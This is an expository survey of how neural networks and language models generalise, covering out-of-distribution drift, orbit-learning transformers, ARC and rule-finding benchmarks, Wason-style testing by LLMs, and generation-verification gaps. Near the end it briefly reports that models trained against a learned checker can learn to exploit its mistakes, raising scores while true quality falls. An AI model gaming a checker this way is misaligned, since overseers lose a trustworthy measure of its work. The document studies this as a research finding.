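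Their explanation is that training aligns each layer's weights with patterns common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so the signal they send through the network shrinks from layer to layer until the bias terms dominate the output. Setting the signal at a late layer to zero gave an output close to the constant guess. But Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool a network, and they don't claim to know exactly when the drift will occur. The trend is an average, so some individual inputs may still get confident wrong answers.

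Whether the drift lowers a model's confidence depends on the training data. With ten equally common classes, confidence falls to about 10 per cent. If 95 per cent of the scans used to train a medical classifier were healthy, the same drift would produce 95 per cent confidence that an unfamiliar scan is healthy. The house-price model would drift towards the price of an average flat, which is wrong for a villa but doesn't look absurd. Rocha and colleagues consider such plausible constants more dangerous in some respects than extreme predictions, because they arouse less suspicion.

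Developers can benefit from the drift by making the constant guess safe. Kang and colleagues trained some networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming one blindly gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that drifts towards the constant guess will tend to abstain.

The findings are consistent if we account for the type of network and how its inputs change. Rocha and colleagues expect runaway predictions from networks that have few inputs, numerical outputs with no upper or lower limit, and no normalisation, a step that rescales the signal between layers. They expect predictions to drift to a constant when there are many inputs, when normalisation limits the signal, or when the outputs are probabilities. This division is reasonable, but they argue for the claim about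 networks with many inputs without testing it themselves. The use of probabilities also explains less than it seems to, because a network can still assign a wrong answer the maximum probability of 1.

For classifiers, it is more useful to ask whether the signal grows or shrinks. In the network without bias terms, making the signal ten times stronger raises confidence from 62 to 99.3 per cent, while making it ten times weaker lowers confidence to 51 per cent. Hein and colleagues scaled the input up without limit, which strengthens the signal. Kang and colleagues changed what the images showed, which usually weakened the signal, and their theory covers only inputs of limited size.

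### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also be accurate on new cases without having learned the rule that produced them. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained this with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Kepler's description is enough to predict a planet's position, but Newton's law also applies to other problems, such as the tides.

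Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained on orbits would make the same step. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded each one as a sequence of 1,000 positions. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On new solar systems its R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, was above 0.9999. Simply assuming that the planet stays where it is gave a mean squared error about 6,000 times larger than the transformer's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times larger 100 steps ahead.

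Next came fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a network on a small set of new data. The researchers gave the network the true gravitational force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system's planets, and asked it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas. One was

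F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't mention distance at all. None resembled Newton's law.

For comparison, they used what they call an oracle, a simple method that receives the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two training cases with the most similar values. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so the labelled examples were enough for a learner given the right quantities.

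The experiment is good evidence that the network's force predictions don't follow Newton's law, but it doesn't establish that the network uses a different law for each sample. According to the paper's appendix, the five formulas came from one fine-tuned network, and the samples were random selections of 1,000 points from the same test set. If the predictions follow no short formula, small differences between samples can change which formula fits best.

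### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues also devised a test, called an inductive bias probe, that doesn't depend on one quantity such as force. Starting from the no-free-lunch theorem, they asked which functions a trained network favours when it learns something new from little data.

The simplest version uses a marker that moves along a row of five positions, starting at position 1. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it at position 2. A network first learns to predict legal moves. The researchers then give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If the network has learned to track position, a copy should give the two sequences the same label every time, even if it was trained on neither. Two scores summarise the results:

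R-IB = P(same prediction | same position)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different positions)

Both are needed, because a network that predicts 1 for everything would get a perfect score on R-IB. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On the five-position task, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running summary at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

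For orbits, the true state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so the researchers used random linear functions of the state as labels. They checked whether two points that got similar predictions from the oracle also got similar ones from the network. The network often gave different predictions for very similar states, and it also gave similar predictions for very different ones.

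Experiments with the board game Othello gave a clue to what such networks learn instead. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time, but scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board from the list of moves often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. The networks also tended to treat different boards as alike if they had the same legal moves. Training had rewarded them only for predicting the next move, which doesn't require knowing the whole board.

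But the probe's scores are hard to interpret on their own. On Othello, an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the probe's two measures, no worse than the trained one on the first and better on the second. When both then learned to judge which player had more pieces, the trained network was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 per cent. Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores did better on new tasks of this kind, and report correlations of up to 0.97, without a plus or minus sign. Recomputing the correlations with accuracy from their published scores gives negative values for all three tasks, the strongest being −0.96, so higher probe scores went with lower accuracy. A single untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of this. The Othello results therefore don't support using the probe to predict how well a network will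 learn a new task.

### Objections and later work on the orbits

One objection to the force test is that a network that sees only positions can't work out the force on a planet without knowing the planet's mass. Almost nothing about that mass can be inferred from its orbit, because a heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same path around the same star. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces along each orbit, which removes the effect of mass. In the larger test, they included two known forces from every test orbit in the training data. One would be enough for a learner that applied Newton's law, since a force of 4 units at distance 1 means a force of 1 unit at distance 2. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and its force predictions led to the formula F ∝ m₁/e^r, which is also wrong.

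The comparison with the oracle is less fair, because the oracle is given the quantities that the network has to work out from coordinates. The researchers also chose test points whose states were close to those in the training data, which suits a method that copies its nearest neighbours. The oracle shows that the task is possible with the right quantities, but not how hard it is to find them.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to how positions were represented by Vafa and colleagues, who divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The network therefore began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network's internal representation of the bins only roughly matched their real order (R² = 0.86), so a circular orbit became a blurred cloud.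 Without accurate distances, a network can't compute a force that depends on them.

They then trained their own networks on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal values (R² of about 0.998) better than the force (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read the force better than the shape, and R² for the force rose to 0.999. The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who looked only at prediction error would have chosen the one that fitted ellipses.

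There is a simple reason why two positions favour forces. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network that sees only two positions can predict the next one accurately only by computing something equivalent to the acceleration. This was possible in Liu and colleagues' data because every star had the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data the star's mass varied, so two positions would not have been enough to determine the next. Liu and colleagues tested only whether the force could be read from the network's internal values. They did not fine-tune their networks to predict forces or run the inductive bias probe, so their work identifies a likely cause of the original failure but doesn't show that the networks would pass the original tests.

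Some orbital data fit more than one force law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) compares an inverse-square force with one that grows in proportion to distance. Both can produce exactly the same circular orbit at distance 1, so no amount of data from that orbit would distinguish them. But a body that starts from rest at distance 2 reaches distance 1 after 1.05 units of time under the growing force and 2.57 under the inverse-square force. Vafa and colleagues' network was trained on ellipses of many sizes and shapes, which do distinguish the two forces.

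Real orbits are also enough for a learner with a different hypothesis space. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) describes a method that builds explicit formulas, and reports that it recovered the inverse-square law from the orbits of 308 asteroids. That law also performed best on 31 asteroids held back from the fitting, and the estimate of the Sun's pull was about 0.06 per cent below the accepted value. This doesn't repeat the transformer experiment, but it suggests that the obstacle was the transformer's bias or its representation of the data, not a lack of information in orbits.

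### Underspecification and larger systems

Before the orbit experiments, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) had described part of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data but behave differently when conditions change. This can happen even when the networks differ only in their random starting weights. In the camel example, a classifier that relies on the animal's outline gets the same score as one that relies on the sand, as long as every camel is in a desert. The two disagree about a camel in a car park, and the original test score gives no reason to prefer either.

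Underspecification can affect a system of any size, but the small experiments can't show how often it causes errors in a large one. The edge of the training range is obvious for x² on [−3, 3], but nobody can say with confidence which questions fall outside the training range of a language model trained on much of the web. The same uncertainty affects weather models when conditions exceed any in their records. Transformers also normally rescale their internal signals between layers, so results about signals that grow without limit don't carry over directly.

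The orbit network also differs from a general language model in its training data, which contained only coordinates. A language model has been trained on text about Newton's law and could apply the law if it recognised the problem. Vafa and colleagues tested this on a small scale with three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five simulated solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions and the true strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most predictions were poor, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so a model that could apply the law might still have failed because it didn't recognise the quantity. All three models have since been superseded, and five solar systems are too few to estimate how often even those models would fail.

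## Experiments on finding a rule from a few examples

In the orbit experiments, researchers inferred a network's rule indirectly, from its predictions. In other experiments, they give a learner a few examples of a rule and ask it to state the rule or apply it to a new case. The experimenter may fix the examples in advance or let the learner choose further cases to test.

### ARC puzzles and program search

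The computer scientist François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few demonstration pairs, each with an input grid of coloured squares and an output grid. The solver has to find the rule that turns every input into its output, then apply it to a new input. For example, each input might contain two shapes, and its output might be the same grid with the larger shape recoloured red.

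One way to solve such puzzles is to search for a program that performs the transformation:

1. A language model reads the demonstration pairs and writes several short candidate programs.
2. A computer runs each program on the demonstration inputs.
3. It keeps the programs that reproduce every demonstration output.
4. If none does, the model sees the mistakes of the best program and writes new candidates.
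5. A surviving program produces the answer for the test input.

A program can pass every demonstration and still be wrong. Suppose the correct rule is to recolour the larger shape, and that shape happens to be on the left in all three demonstrations. The program "recolour the left-hand shape" then passes too, but it fails if the larger shape in the test grid is on the right. If position is unrelated to size, this coincidence occurs in one puzzle in eight, and a search through thousands of programs will find many other coincidences. A program that just lists the three demonstration inputs with their outputs also passes, but it has no answer for the test grid. When the programs that pass disagree, the solver needs an inductive bias to choose between them, such as a preference for the shortest program or the most common answer.

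Scores on these puzzles have risen quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in 2025, the best score rose from about 3 per cent in May 2025 to above 90 per cent in 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces fixed demonstrations with interactive environments where the solver must act to discover the rules. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, humans can solve all of the environments, while the best AI model at release scored 0.50 per cent.

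*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation treats the Standard score as the one for like-for-like comparison. The 37-point difference shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model.

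### Proposing a rule and applying it

An ARC-AGI-2 score counts correct output grids, so it doesn't show whether the solver found a general rule. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested finding a rule separately from producing correct outputs, using GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. GPT-4 proposed up to five rules in each of up to three rounds. An interpreter, a program that carries out a rule exactly, ran the rules on the examples, and GPT-4 then revised the best one using its errors. For comparison, GPT-4 also answered new cases directly, without stating a rule.

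In one test, GPT-4 saw 14 examples and then had to translate commands made of invented words into sequences of colours. When it answered directly, it got 61.7 per cent of the translations right but never got a whole set right. When it wrote rules and an interpreter program applied them, every translation was right in 85 per cent of the sets. When GPT-4 applied the same rules itself, that figure fell almost to zero. A model that can run code avoids many of these errors in applying rules, if it can write its rule as a program.

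The proposals were much weaker on a version of ARC with five-by-five grids, where the loop completely solved only 14.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 13.8 per cent for direct answers. Qiu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to patch a failed rule when it should have replaced it. In one case, it first proposed removing the number 2 from a list, then, after seeing its errors, proposed removing 6 if the list contained one and otherwise removing 2. A patch like this can raise the score on the examples without bringing the rule closer to the true one.

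Selecting rules by how well they fit the examples may have encouraged such errors. In the translation test, GPT-4 did better with one proposal per round (95 per cent of sets) than with five (85 per cent), and the paper suggests that picking the best fit from five proposals tended to select rules that were too specific to the examples. When the researchers corrupted one of eight examples in a task about lists, GPT-4's performance fell substantially, and by a larger proportion than that of human participants.

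### Fitting every example without finding the rule

More recent models are much better at fitting examples, but many of the rules they find still fail on new cases. *Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) measured both. Each task shows several small worlds, each containing a few objects. The model is told which objects have the properties P and Q, which pairs stand in the relations R and S, and which objects belong to an unknown concept. It has to write one logical formula that picks out exactly the objects belonging to the concept in every world. Under one possible formula, for example, an object belongs if it stands in relation R to something with property Q.

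Because the worlds are small and completely described, a program can check any formula exactly and list the objects it gets wrong. Hypothesis Frontier uses this list to guide the search. If a formula includes objects that don't belong, software tries adding a condition to exclude them. If it misses objects that do belong, the software tries adding an alternative that covers them. The language model then receives the best formula so far, along with its remaining errors, and proposes another. This repeats for up to six rounds.

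For comparison, the same models received the original question up to six times, and the program kept the formula that fitted best. In all nine comparisons, Hypothesis Frontier more often found a formula that fitted all the training worlds, by 6.2 to 25 percentage points. Two of the nine differences could be due to chance. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback to the model from that of the automatic edits.

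Batzoglou then tested the final formulas on holdout worlds that had played no part in the search. These are the results for three models on a set of 64 difficult tasks:

| Model and method | Fits all training worlds | Also fits all holdout worlds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated question | 78.1% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hypothesis Frontier | 89.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated question | 56.2% | 28.1% |
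| GPT-5.6 Terra, Hypothesis Frontier | 81.2% | 32.8% |
| Grok 4.5, repeated question | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Grok 4.5, Hypothesis Frontier | 51.6% | 18.8% |

With Hypothesis Frontier, GPT-5.6 Sol fitted every training example in 57 of the 64 tasks, but only 21 of those formulas also worked on every holdout world. Terra gained 25 points on the training worlds but less than 5 on the holdout worlds. Grok 4.5 did worse on the holdout worlds, the only such case among the nine comparisons. An exact checker can guarantee that a formula fits the examples, but a search guided by that checker also finds more formulas that fit them without capturing the underlying rule.

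Many of these formulas were very long because they described separate cases in the training worlds instead of one pattern. The task generator had used a reference formula to label the objects. Every formula no larger than its reference was right on all the holdout worlds, compared with at most 1.7 per cent of those that exceeded it by more than 25 logical elements. When two formulas for the same task were both larger than the reference, the shorter one did no better. Users wouldn't know the size of the reference formula, so they couldn't use this comparison as a warning in practice.

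Batzoglou tested a conventional solver with a stronger bias, which uses no language model and starts with a few compact kinds of formula chosen to suit these tasks. On a larger set of 300 tasks, it fitted the training worlds in 59.7 per cent of tasks and the holdout worlds in 54.3 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro with Hypothesis Frontier did better on the training worlds (67.3 per cent) but worse on the holdout worlds (35.7 per cent). A second solver, which searched a more general set of formulas, scored 41.3 per cent on the training worlds and 14.0 per cent on the holdout worlds. The first solver did well because its designer had restricted it to formulas like those the benchmark used, but a scientist facing an unknown law cannot be sure which formulas to search.

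### Do models prefer simpler explanations?

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested directly whether models find the simplest explanation. They invented small worlds in which made-up categories form a hierarchy, from broad to narrow. They removed some facts (a real-world equivalent would be "all cats are mammals") and gave the model observations that followed from the missing facts. The model had to propose hypotheses to explain the observations.

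Their main measures distinguish an explanation that works from the simplest one. A model's answer has weak accuracy if it explains every observation, and strong accuracy if it exactly matches the removed facts. A third measure, quality, rewards hypotheses that each explain a lot. If an answer explains all the observations, its quality is

average uses per proposed hypothesis ÷ average uses per true hypothesis

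where a use is one appearance in the proofs of the observations. Suppose three cats called Amy, Polly and Sally are all cute. The hypothesis "all cats are cute" accounts for three observations. A model that instead proposes "Amy is cute", "Polly is cute" and "Sally is cute" has three hypotheses that account for one each. This gives it a quality of 1/3, and it has learned nothing about a fourth cat.

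Each combination of settings had 100 problems. When a tree had only one level of branching and one missing fact, all the models got more than 80 per cent right by either measure of accuracy. With several missing facts, adding a second level lowered accuracy from above 80 to below 50 per cent for every model in the basic test except GPT-4o. In the tallest trees, models explained all the observations at least 20 per cent of the time, but rarely found the simplest set of hypotheses. In a revised version of the paper, GPT-5.4 did better than the older Llama 3 model but still often gave explanations that worked but weren't the simplest.

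Models sometimes repeated the observations, or proposed a separate fact about each narrow kind when one fact about a broader kind would have covered them all. Training on similar problems raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 11 points on the simplest trees but by only 1.5 points on the tallest.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found models that missed the more complex of several valid rules. The two results are compatible, because a model may favour a short rule when it can find one easily and fall back on a list of special cases when it can't. GPT-4's patched rules and the long formulas in Batzoglou's experiment fit this account, although none of the studies tested it. In their measure, Sun and Saparov assume that the simplest explanation is the right one, which is true in their worlds only because they built them that way.

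### Wason's 2-4-6 task

A learner that can test new cases can try to eliminate some of the rules that fit its examples, whereas with fixed examples it can only choose among them. In 1960, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fitted. They had 45 minutes, could announce a rule at any time and could continue after a wrong announcement. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six people gave the correct rule at their first announcement and 21 had done so by the end.

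Suppose someone thinks the rule is "even numbers increasing by two". If she tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, the answer is yes both times. These are positive tests, because the numbers fit her hypothesis. They also fit the true rule, so neither answer shows which rule is right. A negative test uses numbers that don't fit her hypothesis. If she tries 1, 2, 3 and hears yes, her hypothesis is wrong. But negative tests don't always help. If she tries 6, 4, 2 and hears no, she still can't tell which rule is right, because the numbers fit neither rule.

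Wason calculated the ratio of tests that were incompatible with a person's current hypothesis to tests that were compatible with it. The ratio averaged 1.79 for people whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for the others. Psychologists came to describe the preference for compatible tests as confirmation bias, an irrational tendency to look for agreement.

In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed that this conclusion was too general. Whether a positive test can refute a hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, set out the possible cases, which the following examples illustrate for Wason's rule:

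| Hypothesis | Relation to "increasing numbers" | Tests that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers increasing by two | Narrower | Negative: 1, 2, 3 gets a yes |
| Three different numbers | Broader | Positive: 6, 4, 2 gets a no |
| Three even numbers | Partly overlapping | Positive: 6, 4, 2 gets a no; negative: 1, 2, 3 gets a yes |

Positive tests can refute a wrong hypothesis unless it is narrower than the true rule. Wason's example of 2, 4, 6 creates this problem because it suggests a much narrower rule than the one he had in mind.

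In other situations, positive tests are far more efficient. Suppose the true rule and the hypothesis each cover 1 per cent of all cases, and half of the cases covered by each are also covered by the other. A random positive test refutes the hypothesis half the time. A random negative test does so only about once in 200 times, because nearly every case outside the hypothesis is also outside the true rule. Similarly, a doctor looking for the cause of a rare disease would learn little from examining random healthy people who lack the suspected cause.

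### Language models that choose their own tests

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's task for language models. Each game begins with three numbers that fit four rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". The model guesses the hidden rule, proposes three new numbers, learns whether they fit the hidden rule and guesses again, for 45 rounds. Another model turns each guess into code, which is used to classify the next test as positive or negative. The researchers ran 80 games with each combination of model and instructions.

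The study reports eleven sets of results from eight models, because it tested three Qwen3 models both with and without written reasoning. With ordinary instructions, every model made more positive tests than negative ones. The ratio of negative to positive tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so the most one-sided model made about seven positive tests for every negative one. Success rates ranged from 6 to 73 per cent, and models that made a larger share of negative tests tended to succeed more often.

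The researchers then tried two sets of instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Under the first, the model had to pick a feature of an example and test numbers with the opposite feature. Under the second, it had to find two rules, one for numbers called "DAX" and one for all the rest, called "MED", and these names replaced the answers "yes" and "no". The paper reports that such prompts raised average success from 42 to 56 per cent.

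The study's results show that these averages cover only the six settings in which models wrote out their reasoning. The other five settings averaged about 19 per cent with ordinary instructions and about the same across the two new prompts. The new prompts therefore helped models that were already reasoning at length but brought no overall gain for the others.

Because the researchers changed the instructions, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between models, but it doesn't prove that negative tests caused the improvement. The advice to test opposites also made most of the reasoning models write more per turn, which could have helped by itself. One model, QwQ-32B, improved from 50 to 59 per cent with this advice even though its ratio hardly changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. The score also counts a game as a success if any of the model's guesses is right, even if the model later abandons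 that guess, which is a much weaker requirement than settling on the correct rule.

The researchers also trained models on tests produced with the advice to consider opposites, so that the models would follow the advice without being given it. A small Qwen3 model trained this way did better on other rule-finding games, and on mathematics problems when it could try again after being told its answer was wrong. On one set of competition problems, its final accuracy rose from 33 to 60 per cent. For a larger model, the gains in mathematics were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers compared these models with models that had not received this training, not with models trained on tests from ordinary instructions, so the gain in mathematics might not come from a reduced preference for positive tests.

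The hidden rule in this study can be narrower than the model's guess. If a model guesses "all positive" for 97, 67, 37 when the rule is "all prime", the positive test 8, 6, 4 refutes the guess because those numbers aren't prime. A low ratio therefore doesn't always indicate poor testing. Bertolazzi and colleagues designed their games to avoid this ambiguity by making the first guess likely to be too narrow.

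In one experiment, players have to find a hidden category of things. One game starts with three animals, "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis". All three are vertebrates, but the hidden category is "animal". On each of its 20 turns, the player can either propose three more items and learn whether they all fit, or give an answer and learn whether it is correct. A player that thinks the category is "vertebrates" won't discover its mistake by proposing more vertebrates, because they will always fit, but proposing three insects would show that the category is wider.

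Twelve models played 100 games each. The most successful, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the category in 75 per cent of its games. Models that used a larger share of positive tests tended to succeed less often (correlation −0.78). The same pattern appeared within individual models. For example, positive tests made up about 20 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the games it won and 50 per cent in those it lost. Under the study's statistical model, a typical player would have an 88 per cent chance of success with only negative tests and a 10 per cent chance with only positive ones.

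These figures probably overstate what a player would gain just by making more negative tests. Some categories were much harder than others, and the hardest, "artifact", had both the lowest success rates and the highest shares of positive tests. Difficulty could therefore explain part of the link between positive testing and failure. Poor hypotheses also played a role, because no choice of tests will find the right rule if the learner never proposes it. In 92 per cent of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat considered at least one irrelevant rule about the words themselves, such as their spelling.

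Each model also judged its own games, in a separate conversation, so a model that knew little about animals might have given itself wrong feedback. A person checked a sample of the judgements and found that most models were right about 85 to 95 per cent of the time. Errors in this sample had no clear effect on success after controlling for the share of positive tests.

### Does written reasoning change how models test?

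The two studies had different results on whether reasoning models make more negative tests. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' games, only 24 to 39 per cent of the tests made by the stronger reasoning models (GPT-5.2-Chat, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-OSS-20B) were positive, compared with 66 to 82 per cent for models without reasoning. But when Jhaveri and colleagues switched on written reasoning in the three Qwen3 models, the share of positive tests rose. For the largest model, the ratio of negative to positive tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so positive tests rose from about 67 to 88 per cent of the total. Its success rate still rose, from 33 to 41 per cent.

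The Qwen3 comparison is better evidence about the effect of written reasoning, because it uses the same models with reasoning on and off. The models in the other study also differ in size, training and age, and two small reasoning models did worse than every model without reasoning. The studies also counted tests differently. Jhaveri and colleagues checked whether the numbers fitted the stated rule, while Bertolazzi and colleagues asked the judge what the player had intended. Most likely, writing out reasoning doesn't by itself make a model seek negative tests, but some newer models have learned to do so. Neither study can show what in their training made the difference.

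### Games with one known answer

These games have a judge who knows the answer, whereas scientists who announce a wrong law usually have no one to tell them so. In the category game, the judge told players when they were wrong, so they could use announcements as tests. Llama 4 Maverick did this almost seven times per game.

The games also give answers to tests that are immediate, free and nearly always correct. In a laboratory, a contradictory result may come from a faulty instrument, as with OPERA's apparently faster-than-light neutrinos, so a player that drops its hypothesis after every contradiction could do well in a game but badly in a laboratory. The hidden rule is always one that the designer could state in a few words, so the games don't test whether a model can invent a new concept.

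A model may also remember a familiar rule instead of inferring it from the examples. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SCIGAME* with simulations of 20 well-known scientific laws and 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026, along with altered versions of each. In one test, models saw four observations and had to write the exact formula. They succeeded 58.6 per cent of the time on average with the well-known laws, but no model found the altered version of any of them. For the relations from recent papers, average success was 21.3 per cent with the originals and 8.9 per cent with the altered versions.

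Zhao and colleagues suggest that knowing the familiar laws may keep models from accepting the altered ones. But four observations rarely determine an unfamiliar formula, so a learner without this bias would often fail too. When models succeed with real laws, they may therefore be relying more on memory than on the observations. Letting models choose their own experiments helped some and hurt others. With the altered recent relations, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 9.7 to 16.7 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 8.3 to 1.4 per cent.

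The design of a game determines which kind of test works best. Bertolazzi and colleagues started their players with examples from a narrow category, so negative tests were the right choice for most of the game. They compare this to the history of physics, in which Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of a broader theory, but acknowledge that such replacements are only one part of science. If a drug works in only some of the patients it was meant for, the hypothesis was too broad, and testing the drug on more of those patients exposes the error. Researchers don't usually know in advance whether a hypothesis is too narrow or too broad, so they have reason to use both kinds of test.

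## Experiments comparing how well language models produce and check answers

Most of the rule-finding games had a checker that knew the hidden rule. When nobody knows the answer, developers often have a language model check the candidate answers, sometimes the same model that wrote them. The formal results on checking show that producing an answer can be harder or easier than checking one, depending on the problem, so researchers have to measure which is harder for a given model.

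To measure the generation-verification gap, researchers ask a model questions and score its answers. They then show the same model right and wrong candidate answers and score how well it tells them apart. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the example of asking a model "What is the capital of France?" and, separately, "Is Paris the capital of France?"

The two scores aren't directly comparable. A model that knows nothing about a subject will get almost every open question wrong, but if half the candidates are right, it will get half the verdicts right by guessing. If 90 per cent of the candidates are wrong, it can score 90 per cent by rejecting everything. Davidson and colleagues therefore define an adjusted score,

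share of verdicts that are right − max(α, 1 − α)

where α is the share of wrong candidates. The adjustment makes a large difference to their own results. On stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, GPT-5.4 produced the right answer 45 per cent of the time and gave the right verdict 73 per cent of the time. The raw gap is 28 points, but the verdicts were only 23 points better than guessing. The much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano produced almost no right answers and got 39 per cent of its verdicts right, which is worse than guessing. Its raw gap is 39 points, so a larger gap doesn't always mean a better checker.

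Some researchers use the same name for a different quantity. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the gap as the share of questions for which at least one of several sampled answers is right, minus the share for which the checker selects a right one. If those shares are 80 and 50 per cent, the gap is 30 percentage points. A large gap in this sense means that the checker is poor, whereas for Davidson and colleagues it means that the model checks answers better than it produces them.

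The result also depends on which wrong answers the model has to reject, since "banana" is easier to rule out as the capital of France than "London". In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Errors by stronger models were harder to catch. Checkers recognised right answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they caught errors. Where possible, the researchers gave each checker four right and four wrong answers per problem. This makes the comparison fair, but in practice the answers to be checked are seldom half right and half wrong.

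### What an imperfect checker accepts

Suppose 10 per cent of candidates are right, and a checker accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates it accepts nine of the ten right ones and 18 of the 90 wrong ones. Only nine of the 27 accepted answers are right, or one in three. In general,

share of accepted answers that are right = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

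where b is the share of candidates that are right, t is the share of right ones accepted and f is the share of wrong ones accepted. The same checker gives very different results as b changes:

| Candidates that are right | Accepted answers that are right | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.6% | 7.6 points |
| 50% | 81.8% | 31.8 points |
| 10% | 33.3% | 23.3 points |
| 1% | 4.3% | 3.3 points |
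| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points |

The last row applies to a program that proposes 1,000 hypotheses, one of them correct. The checker accepts about 200 wrong hypotheses and has a one in ten chance of rejecting the correct one. Making it accept every correct hypothesis would hardly help, because nearly all the hypotheses it accepts would still be wrong. For half of the accepted hypotheses to be correct, the checker would have to accept only about one in 1,100 wrong hypotheses, instead of one in five.

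Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that real checkers do worse than the figures in this table when right answers are rare. Right answers are usually rare because the problem is hard, and checkers recognise fewer right answers on hard problems. If t falls to 60 per cent when 1 per cent of candidates are right, only 2.9 per cent of accepted answers are right.

A second check helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. If 10 per cent of candidates are right, 69 per cent of the answers accepted by two independent checkers of this quality would be right. Running an identical check twice would leave the share at 33 per cent. Davidson and colleagues found that even models from different companies share many errors. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score 17.2 per cent of the time, about 2.3 times as often as they would with independent errors.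 If the two checkers in the example overlapped to that degree in accepting wrong answers, about half of the answers they both accepted would be right.

Some checkers give a score instead of a verdict, and the user takes the candidate with the highest score. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated this with a checker whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality. Selecting from 4,096 candidates gave 50.2 per cent of the improvement that a perfect checker would have given. This result assumes that the candidates were produced without regard to the checker. If developers train a model to get high scores, it may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. The same paper cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which training against a fixed learned checker kept raising the checker's scores while true quality rose and then fell.

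### Recognising facts and recalling them

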